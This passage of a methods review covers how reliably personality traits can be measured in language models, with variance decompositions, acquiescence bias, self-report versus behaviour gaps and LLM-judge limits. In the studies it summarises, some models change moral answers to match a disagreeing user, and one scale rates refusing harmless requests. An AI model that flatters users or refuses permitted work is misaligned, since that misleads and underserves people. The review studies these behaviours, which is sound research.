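A small persona share can also be desirable. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) studies automated decisions about complaints, using rewrites of each complaint in the styles of different personas. The persona is the person complaining, and it should not affect the remedy. For Jev, one of the systems studied, persona effects that appeared in both of two sets of rewrites explained only 1.6% of the variance within complaints. About half of that variance depended on which language model had written the rewrites. With only one rewrite per persona, the effects of wording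 could easily have looked like discrimination.

### Interactions that the analyses left out

The statistical model in *Stable Personas* has no interactions, so a format that raises the scores of some personas and lowers those of others has little effect on the prompt share. The list of ratings gave the moderate persona its lowest average but the high persona its highest:

| Persona | Text | List of ratings | Paraphrase |
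|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Moderate | 21.1 | 15.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 28.2 | 30.1 | 28.6 |
| Average | 17.0 | 15.4 | 16.3 |

The averages in the last row have a variance of about 0.5, and the persona × format interaction has a variance of about 1.9. The format therefore contributes about four times as much variance through the interaction as through its main effect.

The models also differ in how much the persona changes their scores. Gemini 3 Pro's average rose from 0.0 for the low persona to 31.3 for the high one, while Llama 3.3's rose from 2.3 to 25.8. These differences mostly cancel in an average over personas, so the variance between the models' averages is about 0.5, compared with 1.9 for the persona × model interaction.

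For the three personas, the two interactions together make up about half of the variance that the fitted model would assign to the residual. The researchers describe the residual as fluctuation between conversations under identical conditions, but by this calculation, much of it comes from formats and models. Such conversations were therefore even more stable than the 6.8% suggests, and the 0.5% understates the effect of the prompt. The order of two personas a few points apart could even depend on the format.

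The artifact share also leaves out interactions, and Schwager and colleagues report that large parts of the variation remain unexplained because of them. One likely source is the instruction. One of the five versions tells the model to respond in a way that matches its description, while others only ask how well a statement applies. If models follow the persona more closely when told to match the description, the persona's average effect understates its effect under a clear instruction. Researchers could then address this by always using such an instruction instead of giving up on personas.

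### Model size and reasoning

Model size is another possible explanation for the conflict. *Stable Personas* tested some of the leading models of late 2025, while Schwager and colleagues tested none above 14 billion parameters. Among the models they tested, the effect of the persona did grow with size.

The total effect of the irrelevant prompt parts did not shrink consistently as models got larger. On the Big Five items, the average distance between equivalent prompts fell from 0.82 points for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.58 for the one with 8 billion, but rose from 0.50 to 0.59 between the Ministral models with 3 and 14 billion. A small distance can also mean that a model ignores part of the prompt and so does not react to changes in it. Schwager and colleagues give this explanation for the smallest Llama model, which hardly reacted to some parts.

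The results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that model size is the less important explanation. They gave identical personas to models of different sizes. Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, separated high from low personas by 4.2 standard deviations. By the formula above, the assigned level would explain about 82% of the variance across the two groups, compared with 98% for the 32-billion-parameter version. A small model can thus separate personas well if their descriptions specify the traits. However, they did not vary the prompt format, so their data do not show how much of the separation would remain with a different format.

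In PERSIST, larger models rated the same items more consistently. They also scored closer to the ends of the scale, for example higher on agreeableness and lower on psychopathy. Tosato and colleagues point out that the smaller spread may therefore be a ceiling effect, the problem discussed earlier. An ordinal analysis could test this, but they report only standard deviations of the raw ratings.

Reasoning before answering generally made the ratings in PERSIST more variable, both in open models and in Claude. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model produces a different justification in each run and so reaches different answers. This is plausible, but these runs used a temperature of 0.6 and each had a new item order, so the standard deviation combines the effect of item order with chance in the reasoning. Separating the two would require repeated runs with the same item order. In Xiao's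 study, turning off reasoning in Qwen3-32B reduced the separation between high and low personas only from 13.7 to 12.2.

### Questionnaires and free text

The studies also obtained the models' answers in different ways. Schwager and colleagues read them from token probabilities, which can differ from what a model writes, especially in small models. They argue that this did not cause their results, because two of the Qwen models assigned almost all of the probability to valid options and still reacted strongly to irrelevant changes. This rules out problems with invalid answers, but it doesn't show that written answers would have changed as much, a question they leave open.

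*Stable Personas* found a large gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour in written answers. Without a persona, the models gave themselves 14.7 points for ADHD symptoms, not far below the moderate persona's score. The judges gave the same models' workday descriptions an average of only 2.2. A researcher who used only the questionnaire might conclude that language models have moderate ADHD symptoms by default.

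A second experiment in the same study followed the personas through 18-turn conversations. The high persona's self-report hardly changed, from 28.2 points after turn 6 to 28.4 at the end, while the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The persona may have faded, but the researchers mention other possible causes, such as a change of topic or judges rating longer texts differently. In either case, the stable self-report scores mainly show that the model can still use the description in its prompt to answer a questionnaire.

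Xiao and colleagues also had each persona write three free-text self-introductions and measured seven linguistic features of each text. They calculated the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance that lies between personas. It ranged from 0.17 for MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, to 0.51 for Qwen3-4B. For MiniMax-M2-Her, the other 83% of the variance came from differences between texts by the same persona.

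Averaging several texts can give a reliable score even when single texts are inconsistent. If we treat these correlations as single-text reliabilities, a reliability of 0.80 requires averaging 4 texts per persona for Qwen3-4B and 20 for MiniMax-M2-Her. These numbers apply only to new texts from the same prompt, since the study did not vary the wording of the request. High consistency is not always good. Qwen3-4B had the most consistent personas partly because its introductions followed rigid templates.

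For Qwen3-32B, the intraclass correlation was 0.34, although its high and low personas were extremely far apart on the questionnaire. The two results measure different things, linguistic features and personality traits, but they suggest that the persona share from a questionnaire may not reliably predict how distinct the personas will be in conversation.

### Newer models

None of these decompositions covers the leading models of late 2026. The data for *Stable Personas* and for the study by Haase and colleagues date from December 2025, and the other studies mostly tested smaller open models. The newer *Do AI Personas Grow?* includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose personas varied less in how they changed than those of any other model, with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 points. But that study measured differences between personas without separating them from the effects of prompts.

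*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which also includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, comes closer. For each survey question about cultural values, it calculates three standard deviations. The first measures how much a model's answers to one prompt vary across ten random seeds. The second measures how much its answers vary at temperature 0 across 30 prompt variants, which combine three tones with ten persona wordings. The third measures variation between the models' average answers and serves as the signal. If a model refuses to answer, the study treats its random variation as undefined instead of zero, so that a refusal does not look like perfect stability.

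The method analyzes one question at a time, which is a disadvantage for trait claims. With the illustrative components, the variance between models on a single question is 0.20, less than the 0.23 between prompt variants. Yet a test with eight variants and ten items would rank the same models well.

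## Stable response biases that look like traits

A test is reliable if it ranks models the same way under new wordings and new items. It is valid only if the ranking reflects the trait it is meant to measure. Variance components can establish reliability but not validity, because they separate what stays constant about a model from what changes, and the constant part may not be a trait.

A habit of agreeing with any statement becomes part of a model's universe score. If models differ in this habit, the difference counts as signal, and adding more variants, items and replicates will raise G without bringing the scores closer to the trait.

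Psychologists call this habit acquiescence. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick estimated the effect at around 10% in surveys of people, as cited in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Models can also tend to disagree, or to favor a particular option label.

### Forward and reverse items

Agreement with forward items, such as "You love to help others", counts towards the trait, and agreement with reverse items, such as "You insult people", counts against it. A trait moves the raw answers to forward and reverse items in opposite directions, while a response bias moves them in the same direction. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses this difference to test whether models score differently because of their traits or their biases.

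Let *t* be a model's trait on a scale from 1 to 5, and *b* its bias, which is positive if the model prefers the high end of the scale. Leaving aside noise on single items, the model's average raw answers to forward items (*F*) and reverse items (*R*) are

*F* = *t* + *b*
*R* = (6 − *t*) + *b*.

A model with a trait of 3.5 and a bias of 1 averages 4.5 on forward items and 3.5 on reverse items. A test with only forward items would give it a score of 4.5. A test with only reverse items would give it 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, because the researcher reverses the scale before scoring. With both averages, we can recover the trait and the bias:

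*t* = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2
*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3.

Across many models, the covariance of the two averages is

Cov(*F*, *R*) = Cov(*t* + *b*, −*t* + *b*) = σ²(*b*) − σ²(*t*).

The covariance is positive if models differ more in bias than in the trait, and negative if they differ more in the trait. This holds even if *t* and *b* are correlated, because the terms that contain their covariance cancel. If they are uncorrelated, *F* and *R* both have a variance of σ²(*t*) + σ²(*b*), and their correlation ρ gives the share of the variance that comes from bias:

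σ²(*b*) / (σ²(*t*) + σ²(*b*)) = (1 + ρ)/2.

Noise in individual items pulls ρ towards zero and the share towards 50%. The effect is small in Meyer's study, which has at least 24 items of each kind per trait.

### Bias in 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item Big Five inventory to 56 instruction-tuned models, 46 of them open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 of them commercial models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. The models answered each item in a new conversation at temperature 0. The researchers compared these answers with those of 20,993 people who took the same inventory. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the five traits. The shares in the last row come from the formula above.

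| Respondents | Correlation of forward and reverse averages | Share of variance from bias |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.82 to −0.69 | 9% to 16% |
| All 56 models | 0.61 to 0.81 | 81% to 90% |
| 51 models, without five that gave the same answer to every item | 0.55 to 0.74 | 78% to 87% |

Unlike people, who differ mostly in their traits, these models differ mostly in their biases, and a high G would be little evidence against this. With the illustrative components, 8 variants, 10 items and 1 replicate give a relative error variance of 0.0215 and a G of 0.82. If all ten items are forward and 85% of σ²(*m*) comes from bias, 0.015 is left for the trait, and the scores correlate with the trait at only √(0.015/0.1215) = 0.35.

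If five of the ten items are reverse items instead, the bias cancels out of each model's average. G falls to 0.015/(0.015 + 0.0215) = 0.41, but the correlation with the trait rises to 0.64, so this test measures the trait much better even though it is less reliable.

Real tests show the same pattern. If a share *p* of the items are reverse items, the variance between models after scoring is

σ²(*t*) + (1 − 2*p*)²σ²(*b*),

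so bias contributes most when all items point the same way and nothing when half are reversed. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks, the five Big Five scales and 24 measures of risk preference, with reverse items making up between none and half of each. On those with few or no reverse items, the average correlation between items was 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced ones, the average correlation was close to zero and alpha was sometimes negative. Across all 29, the share of reverse items had a correlation of −0.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −0.41 for people.

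Behavioural tasks had the same problem as questionnaires. In a choice between lotteries, for example, a model that always picks option B looks risk-seeking if B is always the risky option.

The bias does not seem to come from models misreading negations, which are common in reverse items. When the researchers kept only the reverse items without negations, the Big Five correlations changed by at most 0.08. The link between reverse items and consistency also held in ten conditions that varied the option order, the method of reading answers and whether earlier items stayed visible. This is good evidence that the bias does not come from one particular format, although the study did not test a large set of paraphrases.

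### How far the result extends

Like G, the bias share depends on which models the study includes. If the models' traits differed twice as much, σ²(*t*) would be four times as large and a bias share of 85% would fall to 59%. Half of the models in the panel had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Size correlated only weakly with the strength of the bias among the open models (−0.14 to −0.25), but the commercial models were less biased. Their typical bias was about the same as a typical person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion.

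Across the wider set of measures, the average bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for commercial ones and 0.09 for the "average human". The comparison with humans is unfair to the models because averaging thousands of people cancels out opposite biases, which makes the average human less biased than most individuals.

The result also applies only to differences between models in their default state. Serapio-García and colleagues used the same 300-item inventory, on which 40% to 60% of the items for each trait are reversed. A general bias largely cancels out on such a test, so it cannot explain the alphas of 0.95 and above that they found across prompts for GPT-4o. The answers to forward and reverse items must have moved in opposite directions, most likely because of the biographies in the prompts. A model can therefore answer according to the items' content when it plays different characters,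 even if a bias accounts for most of the difference between its default score and another model's.

### Differences that a general bias cannot explain

Models may also differ from each other item by item. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences by asking ten open models to rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, moral or masculine each word is. Five replicates at temperature 1 gave 74.9 million valid ratings. For each scale, the researchers fitted a crossed model like the one in the second section, without a prompt facet:

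*Y* = μ + *i* + *m* + *mi* + *r*.

The items *i* are the words, which are not forward- or reverse-keyed, so the model effect *m* is a tendency to rate everything high or low. Kriegmair and Wulff therefore treat σ²(*m*) as bias and look for individuality in the model × item interaction, which is part of the error in the formula for G.

A trait in a questionnaire is also an interaction in the raw answers, since it raises a model's answers to some items and lowers its answers to others. It becomes part of σ²(*m*) only when the researcher reverse-scores the reverse-keyed items.

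On average, differences between words that all models agreed on explained 32.1% of the variance, and the interaction explained 16.9%. General bias and chance made up the rest. The interaction's share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for whether it is masculine or feminine. In simulated data with no interaction, the estimated interaction stayed below 0.033%.

The differences also followed a pattern specific to each model. Kriegmair and Wulff predicted each model's deviations on one scale from deviations on the other 13. The model's own deviations explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as other models' deviations did.

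This is strong evidence that models differ in more than a general bias, but weaker evidence that they have traits. Each scale had only one prompt, so the interaction includes any effect of the prompt's wording on the ratings of particular words. With the illustrative components, such a study would estimate an interaction of 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22, of which more than half depends on the prompt. The link between scales partly answers this objection, because every scale had its own prompt. But a model that rates "knife" as unusually masculine need not be more or less agreeable than others, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the patterns predict behaviour.

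### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Researchers cannot detect every bias by comparing forward and reverse items. A model trained to present itself favourably may agree that it loves to help others and deny that it insults people. An agreeable model would give the same answers, so the calculation counts the favourable self-description as agreeableness. To detect this bias, researchers have to measure the trait another way, for example by asking people to rate the model's conversations.

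In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a systematic check of this kind, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and calculates the correlations between all the scores. Scores for the same trait should correlate across methods, and these correlations should be higher than those between different traits.

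Suppose every score is the sum of a trait, a method effect that is the same for all traits measured with that method, and noise. If these parts are uncorrelated, the correlation between two scores is the share of variance they have in common. The table compares two invented cases, and noise makes up 20% of the variance in both.

| Pair of scores | Trait 60%, method 20% | Trait 10%, method 70% |
|---|---|---|
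| Same trait, same method, measured twice | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same trait, different methods | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0 | 0 |

The first row gives the reliability, which is the same in both cases. Only the middle rows show that the scores mostly reflect the trait in one case and the method in the other.

The check works only if the methods differ substantially. Two personality questionnaires share most of their method, so the 0.90 correlation that Serapio-García and colleagues found between two inventories is closer to a reliability coefficient than to evidence of validity.

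*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied Campbell and Fiske's criteria to personas drawn from users' chats with AI systems and from material about public figures and fictional characters. For each persona, a model answered an 18-item questionnaire, chose actions in 30 scenarios and answered 18 open questions in writing. An LLM judge scored the written answers. All three methods measured the same six traits, including assertiveness and respectfulness.

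Depending on the dataset, 63% to 75% of the tests met the criteria. For a given trait, the questionnaire scores correlated on average at 0.69 to 0.80 with the scenario choices and at 0.59 to 0.71 with the judged answers. For 75 well-known personas, these scores correlated on average at 0.62 with ratings from an online community.

These results suggest that a persona's self-report can carry over to other kinds of response. However, the same model produced all three sets of answers from the same description, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a shared style may explain part of the agreement. Choosing an action in a written scenario is also fairly similar to answering a questionnaire.

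### Do self-reports predict behaviour?

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 instruction-tuned models with their behaviour. The questionnaires measured the Big Five and self-regulation. The tasks included a card game that rewards and punishes risk, a word-association test for stereotypes, and moral dilemmas in which the user disagreed with the model's first answer. A model counted as sycophantic if it changed its answer to match the user's.

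About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people predicts, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Larger models did somewhat better. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of all associations were in the predicted direction, significantly more than chance.

A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers fitted a separate regression for each model, so the self-reports in each regression could vary only with temperature, the choice among three default system prompts, and chance. Most of that variation would count as noise in a trait study, and noise in a questionnaire should not predict behaviour even if the model has a trait.

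A second experiment in the same study avoids this problem by deliberately changing the persona. Telling models to be agreeable greatly increased their self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. This is better evidence of a gap between self-report and behavior, although an agreeable character does not have to give up its moral opinions when someone disagrees.

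Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models with each other using a new questionnaire about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. This removed another possible explanation for a gap between self-report and behaviour, that questionnaires designed for people cover the wrong things. After 25 models had answered every item 30 times, Contreras selected 100 items for five scales, all with an alpha of at least 0.93. Then 151 people rated samples of the models' answers to everyday requests.

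The average correlation between self-reports and these ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can explain only part of this low correlation. A correlation cannot exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, which set a ceiling of 0.55 to 0.78 for the five scales. Guardedness, the tendency to be cautious and refuse requests, had the highest ceiling, yet its correlation was −0.14. Verbosity was the exception at 0.40, about 71% of its ceiling. With only 25 models, the intervals for single scales are wide, but the interval for the average rules out a strong general relationship. *Stable Personas* reports a similar gap between self-reported symptoms and observer ratings.

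The choice of observer may also matter. On a scale of responsiveness, or how well a model adapts to the user, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with ratings by LLM judges but only 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference was barely significant in a single test, so it needs confirmation. If it is real, LLM judges share some of the bias in self-reports and are a poor second method in a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

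### When the questions reveal what they measure

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) offers an explanation for the gap. Questionnaire items often name the quality they measure, as in "has a forgiving nature", so a model can recognize that an item is about agreeableness and answer all such items alike. The study gave eight open models personality and values questionnaires, then measured how likely each model was to generate various prepared answers to 104 real questions, mostly from chats and advice columns. Earlier research had used ratings from 681 people to link the prepared answers to traits and values.

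Long and short versions of the same questionnaire ranked a model's traits or values similarly, with average rank correlations of 0.77 for traits and 0.74 for values. Questionnaire results had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.31 with results based on generation probabilities. Models could usually identify which quality a questionnaire item measured, but they could almost never do so for the prepared answers.

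To test their explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make the qualities less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The traits then explained 24% of the variance between personality items, down from 49%. The drop for values, from 53% to 43%, was not statistically significant. The rewritten items also agreed somewhat better with the generation probabilities. Recognition therefore seems to account for part of the consistency in personality questionnaires, but some consistency remains when the cues are weaker.

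The generation probabilities are an imperfect measure of behaviour because the probability of a whole answer depends heavily on its length and phrasing, which may hide a trait. Adjusting for length did not close the gap, but phrasing may still add noise. Song and colleagues point out that people's questionnaire scores did predict which of the answers they found similar to their own thinking. That is a less demanding test than the one for the models, because people's similarity ratings are also self-reports.

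Personas widened the gap between the models' questionnaire values and their generation probabilities. When Song and colleagues told models to answer as, for example, an older or a right-wing person, the questionnaire values mostly shifted as they do between real groups of people, but the generation probabilities shifted in directions unrelated to the human differences. Zhang's personas were more consistent across methods, perhaps because their descriptions contained much more than a demographic label and because the models wrote or chose their own answers.

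### Questions about one specific behaviour

Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, so it may be unreasonable to expect a Big Five score to predict how a model plays a card game. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *The Personality Illusion*, take up this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They use the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intention to act, and that this intention predicts the action. They ask the model about the behaviour in question, for example whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

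They tested 11 models on four tasks, giving the questionnaire either earlier in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table shows the correlation between self-report and behaviour for the main item type reported for each task. The last column shows how similar the behaviour was with and without the questionnaire in the conversation.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Similarity of the behaviour |
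|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped word associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, models' self-reports of honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking had an average correlation of 0.40 with their behavior, which is within the usual range for people's intentions and actions. The best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same tasks. Self-reports can therefore predict what a model does next if the questions are specific enough.

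The separate conversations are the better test of a trait, because users do not normally give a model a questionnaire before asking for help. In those conversations, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour mostly held for honesty but disappeared for sycophancy. Self-reports of sycophancy were fairly consistent across the two settings, so the difference came from the behaviour, which the questions had influenced. In the largest Qwen model, the behaviour almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.96 between the two settings.

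On stereotypes, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more biased answers, and this negative correlation was stable. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people who try to suppress a prejudice. The comparison is strained because the correlation in people is usually weak and positive, but the result does show that a self-report can predict behaviour opposite to what it describes.

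Personas made the self-reports more stable in 75% of model-task combinations, but they did not restore the lost correlations. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Asking these two models about a specific behaviour may be a useful substitute for observing it, but a researcher would still have to observe the behaviour in the other nine.

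## The minimum design for a credible trait claim

A D study on the illustrative variance components shows how many prompt variants, items and replicates a claim needs. The last column of the table gives the minimum detectable difference between two models.

| Variants | Items | Replicates | Responses per model | G | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
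| 1 | 10 | 800 | 8,000 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20 | 1 | 80 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 7 | 10 | 1 | 70 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 80 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| 8 | 20 | 1 | 160 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 20 | 1 | 320 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

Replacing eight replicates with eight variants raises G from 0.54 to 0.82 and halves the minimum detectable difference, with the same total of 80 responses. With a single variant, G stays well below 0.80 even with 100 times as many replicates or ten times as many items.

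For a fixed number of responses, one replicate per cell always gives the smallest error, because replacing replicates with new combinations of variant and item leaves the replicate term unchanged and shrinks others. With one replicate per cell, only σ²(*mv*)/*n*ᵥ and σ²(*mi*)/*n*ᵢ depend on the balance between variants and items, and their sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. The best ratio here is 0.06/0.10 = 0.6 variants per item, or about 7 variants and 11 items for a limit of 80 responses.

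Adding items cannot make up for having too few variants. As a test gets longer, every error term except σ²(*mv*)/*n*ᵥ vanishes, so G can never exceed

σ²(*m*) / (σ²(*m*) + σ²(*mv*)/*n*ᵥ).

This ceiling is 0.63 with one variant and 0.77 with two. With three or more variants, a long enough test reaches 0.80:

| Variants | Items needed for a G of 0.80 | Responses per model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough | – |
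| 3 | 42 | 126 |
| 4 | 18 | 72 |
| 5 | 13 | 65 |
| 7 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 |

Claims about levels need more data, because effects that shift all models together also count as error in Phi. Eight variants and 10 items give a Phi of 0.72. Doubling the items to 20 raises it to 0.80.

### What a coefficient of 0.80 means

The target of 0.80 is a convention from psychological testing. Researchers often trace it to Jum Nunnally, whose textbook *Psychometric Theory* suggested about 0.80 for basic research and at least 0.90 for important decisions about individuals. Recent work on language models uses similar values without deriving them. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, call 0.80 a "demanding conventional benchmark", and Stanford AIMS Lab uses 0.90 as its example target.

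Ranking accuracy improves gradually as G rises past 0.80. If all effects are normally distributed, a study with a G of 0.80 puts two randomly chosen models in the wrong order about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for a G of 0.90. With 8 variants and 10 items, about 64% of model pairs have a true difference below the minimum detectable difference of 0.41. A study can therefore have an acceptable G and still be unable to separate most models that are adjacent in its ranking.

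The minimum detectable difference is optimistic for planning a study. If the universe scores of two models differ by exactly 0.41 points, the observed difference will be significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the universe scores must differ by 0.58 points, which comes from replacing 1.96 in the formula with 2.80.

### Messing's study of total evaluation error

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran G and D studies on several real tasks. The framework, which Messing calls total evaluation error, fits a variance model with two-way interactions and then predicts the precision of other designs. In most of the tasks, an LLM judge scores existing text, and the prompt variants reword the judge's instructions.

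One task used AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges classified 141 test cases as safe or unsafe, with five wordings, three temperatures and eight replicates, making 50,760 calls that cost about $12. Another task was closer to a trait measure. Three judges read four models' replies to political questions and either rated how conservative a reply was from 1 to 5 or chose between two replies.

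| Source of variance | Safety | Conservatism, rated 1 to 5 | Conservatism, choice between two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 18% | 72% | 13% |
| Item × judge | 44% | 13% | 30% |
| Residual | 28% | 9% | 31% |
| Everything else, including prompt wording | 10% | 6% | 26% |

Judges in the safety task mostly agreed on the overall rate of safe answers, about 94%, but disagreed about which answers were unsafe. The item × judge interaction's share of variance depends on the scale of analysis, rising from 44% to 87% in a logit model.

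An "item" in the conservatism task is a question together with one model's reply. The 72% therefore includes differences between questions, differences between the four models, and chance variation between replies. Only the differences between models are signal for a claim that one model is more conservative than another, so this decomposition cannot show how well the ratings rank models.

Prompt wording accounts for about 4% of the variance of single ratings in the safety task and 0.46% in the conservatism ratings, but its share grows when ratings are averaged over many items with one wording. In an average over 150 conservatism items, the item component contributes 72.4/150 = 0.48 to the error variance, and the prompt component contributes almost as much, 0.46/1 = 0.46. Messing also deliberately kept the wordings similar and treats the prompt estimates as lower bounds.

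#### Intervals that get worse with more data

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, a property called coverage. Messing tested coverage on 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Three judges scored every match under five wordings.

The usual interval, calculated from one judge and one wording, had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% coverage with 2,000. More matches make the interval narrower, but it stays centred on the average for that judge and wording. If that average differs from the average over all combinations of judge and wording, the interval will almost always exclude the right value once there are enough matches.

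An interval that included the variance between judges and between wordings had at least 95% coverage. It was somewhat too wide for this test because it allowed for new judges and wordings, whereas the true value was an average over the same three judges and five wordings. Trait studies are usually meant to generalize to new wordings, so the extra width is appropriate for them.

Averaging over judges and wordings also made the scores more accurate. Agreement with the human votes rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges rated replies from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared replies directly. In a separate test on 50 political texts, the averaged results agreed with the majority of nine human raters in 80% of cases. Single combinations of judge, wording and temperature agreed in 77.7% of cases on average, and averaging beat 73% of them. Averaging therefore improved only slightly on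 a typical choice, but it protected against the worst ones, which agreed in only 66% of cases.

#### The price of precision

For the safety benchmark, Messing compared the cost and predicted standard error of 360 designs. The starting point was 141 items with one wording, one judge and no replicates.

| Design | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 1 judge, 1 replicate | 1 | Baseline |
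| Best design at the same cost | 1 | 9% lower |
| 3 wordings, 3 judges, 1 replicate | 9 | 49% lower |
| 5 wordings, 3 judges, 8 replicates | 120 | A further 3% lower |

Rearranging the same number of calls therefore helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from adding calls. The extra expense is tiny, since the design with three wordings and three judges costs about 30 cents at the study's average price. Each call costs far more when a model reasons at length or writes long replies, but questionnaires with one-letter answers are among the cheapest tests.

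The advice on what to add first differs between versions of the paper. The April 2026 version recommends doubling the items in the safety benchmark, and gives the reduction in variance as 17.8% in the main text and 38.7% in an appendix. A later version recommends adding judges first, then items. The best addition depends on the starting design, since going from one judge to three removes much more error than going from three to five. Researchers should calculate it from their own variance components instead of following a general order.

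#### A prompt that cut off the answers

Messing also tested models on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, with five prompt variants. One variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies reached the length limit before giving an answer. Messing excluded this variant because all variants had to ask for the same answer format. Counting the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share of the average score's variance to 70%.

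The exclusion is reasonable, since a cut-off reply is a poor measure of the model's knowledge. But the decision about this one variant largely determines whether prompts or questions look like the main source of error. Messing reports both results, so readers can judge the decision. The same problem can occur in personality tests: if one wording leads a model to refuse and the researcher scores refusals as 1, the prompt variance will rise for reasons unrelated to the trait.

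#### Scaffolds, interests and a missing interaction

In the part of the study closest to a ranking of models, Messing reanalyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks for AI agents, and treats scaffolds as prompt variants. The model × scaffold interaction has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The published intervals did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. With the interaction included, they overlapped for all 16.

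With one scaffold, even with unlimited tasks, the minimum detectable difference is 1.96 × √2 × 3.5 = 9.7 points for any claim about scaffolds in general. A developer who always uses the same scaffold can ignore the error from scaffold choice.

MLCommons, the non-profit that publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the study. Messing also contracts for MLCommons, has financial interests in Nvidia, Alphabet, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC, and has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. Google's Gemini was one of the judges in the conservatism task. The paper discloses all of this, and its criticism of single-judge evaluation also applies to the funder's field, so there is no obvious bias in the funder's favour. Independent replications would still be useful.

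The analysis does not include an interaction between the tested model and the judge, as Messing acknowledges. This is the main limitation for trait claims, because a judge biased toward one model's style will overrate that model on every item and distort the rankings.

### LLM judges and the limits of longer tests

Researchers need judges when they measure a trait from written replies or conversations instead of questionnaire answers. The judge is then another facet, and the relative error gains a new term, σ²(*mj*)/*n*ⱼ, where *j* stands for judge, along with smaller terms that shrink as the number of items grows. Anand points out that the new term does not contain the number of items. With one judge and unlimited items, G approaches

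σ²(*m*) / (σ²(*m*) + σ²(*mj*)).

The algebra is the same as for a single prompt variant. Anand estimated this ceiling for four sets of open-ended questions, using quality ratings from 0 to 5. The nine-judge panel includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge, so the six current judges better represent what a researcher would use.

| Set of questions | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for a G of 0.80, six current judges |
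|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Questions chosen to separate models | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1 |

The last column assumes 30 items and three replicates. The unrounded ceiling for MT-Bench with current judges is 0.798, so a single judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of questions. The estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for this one is 0.68 to 0.87), but the formula alone implies that a ceiling exists.

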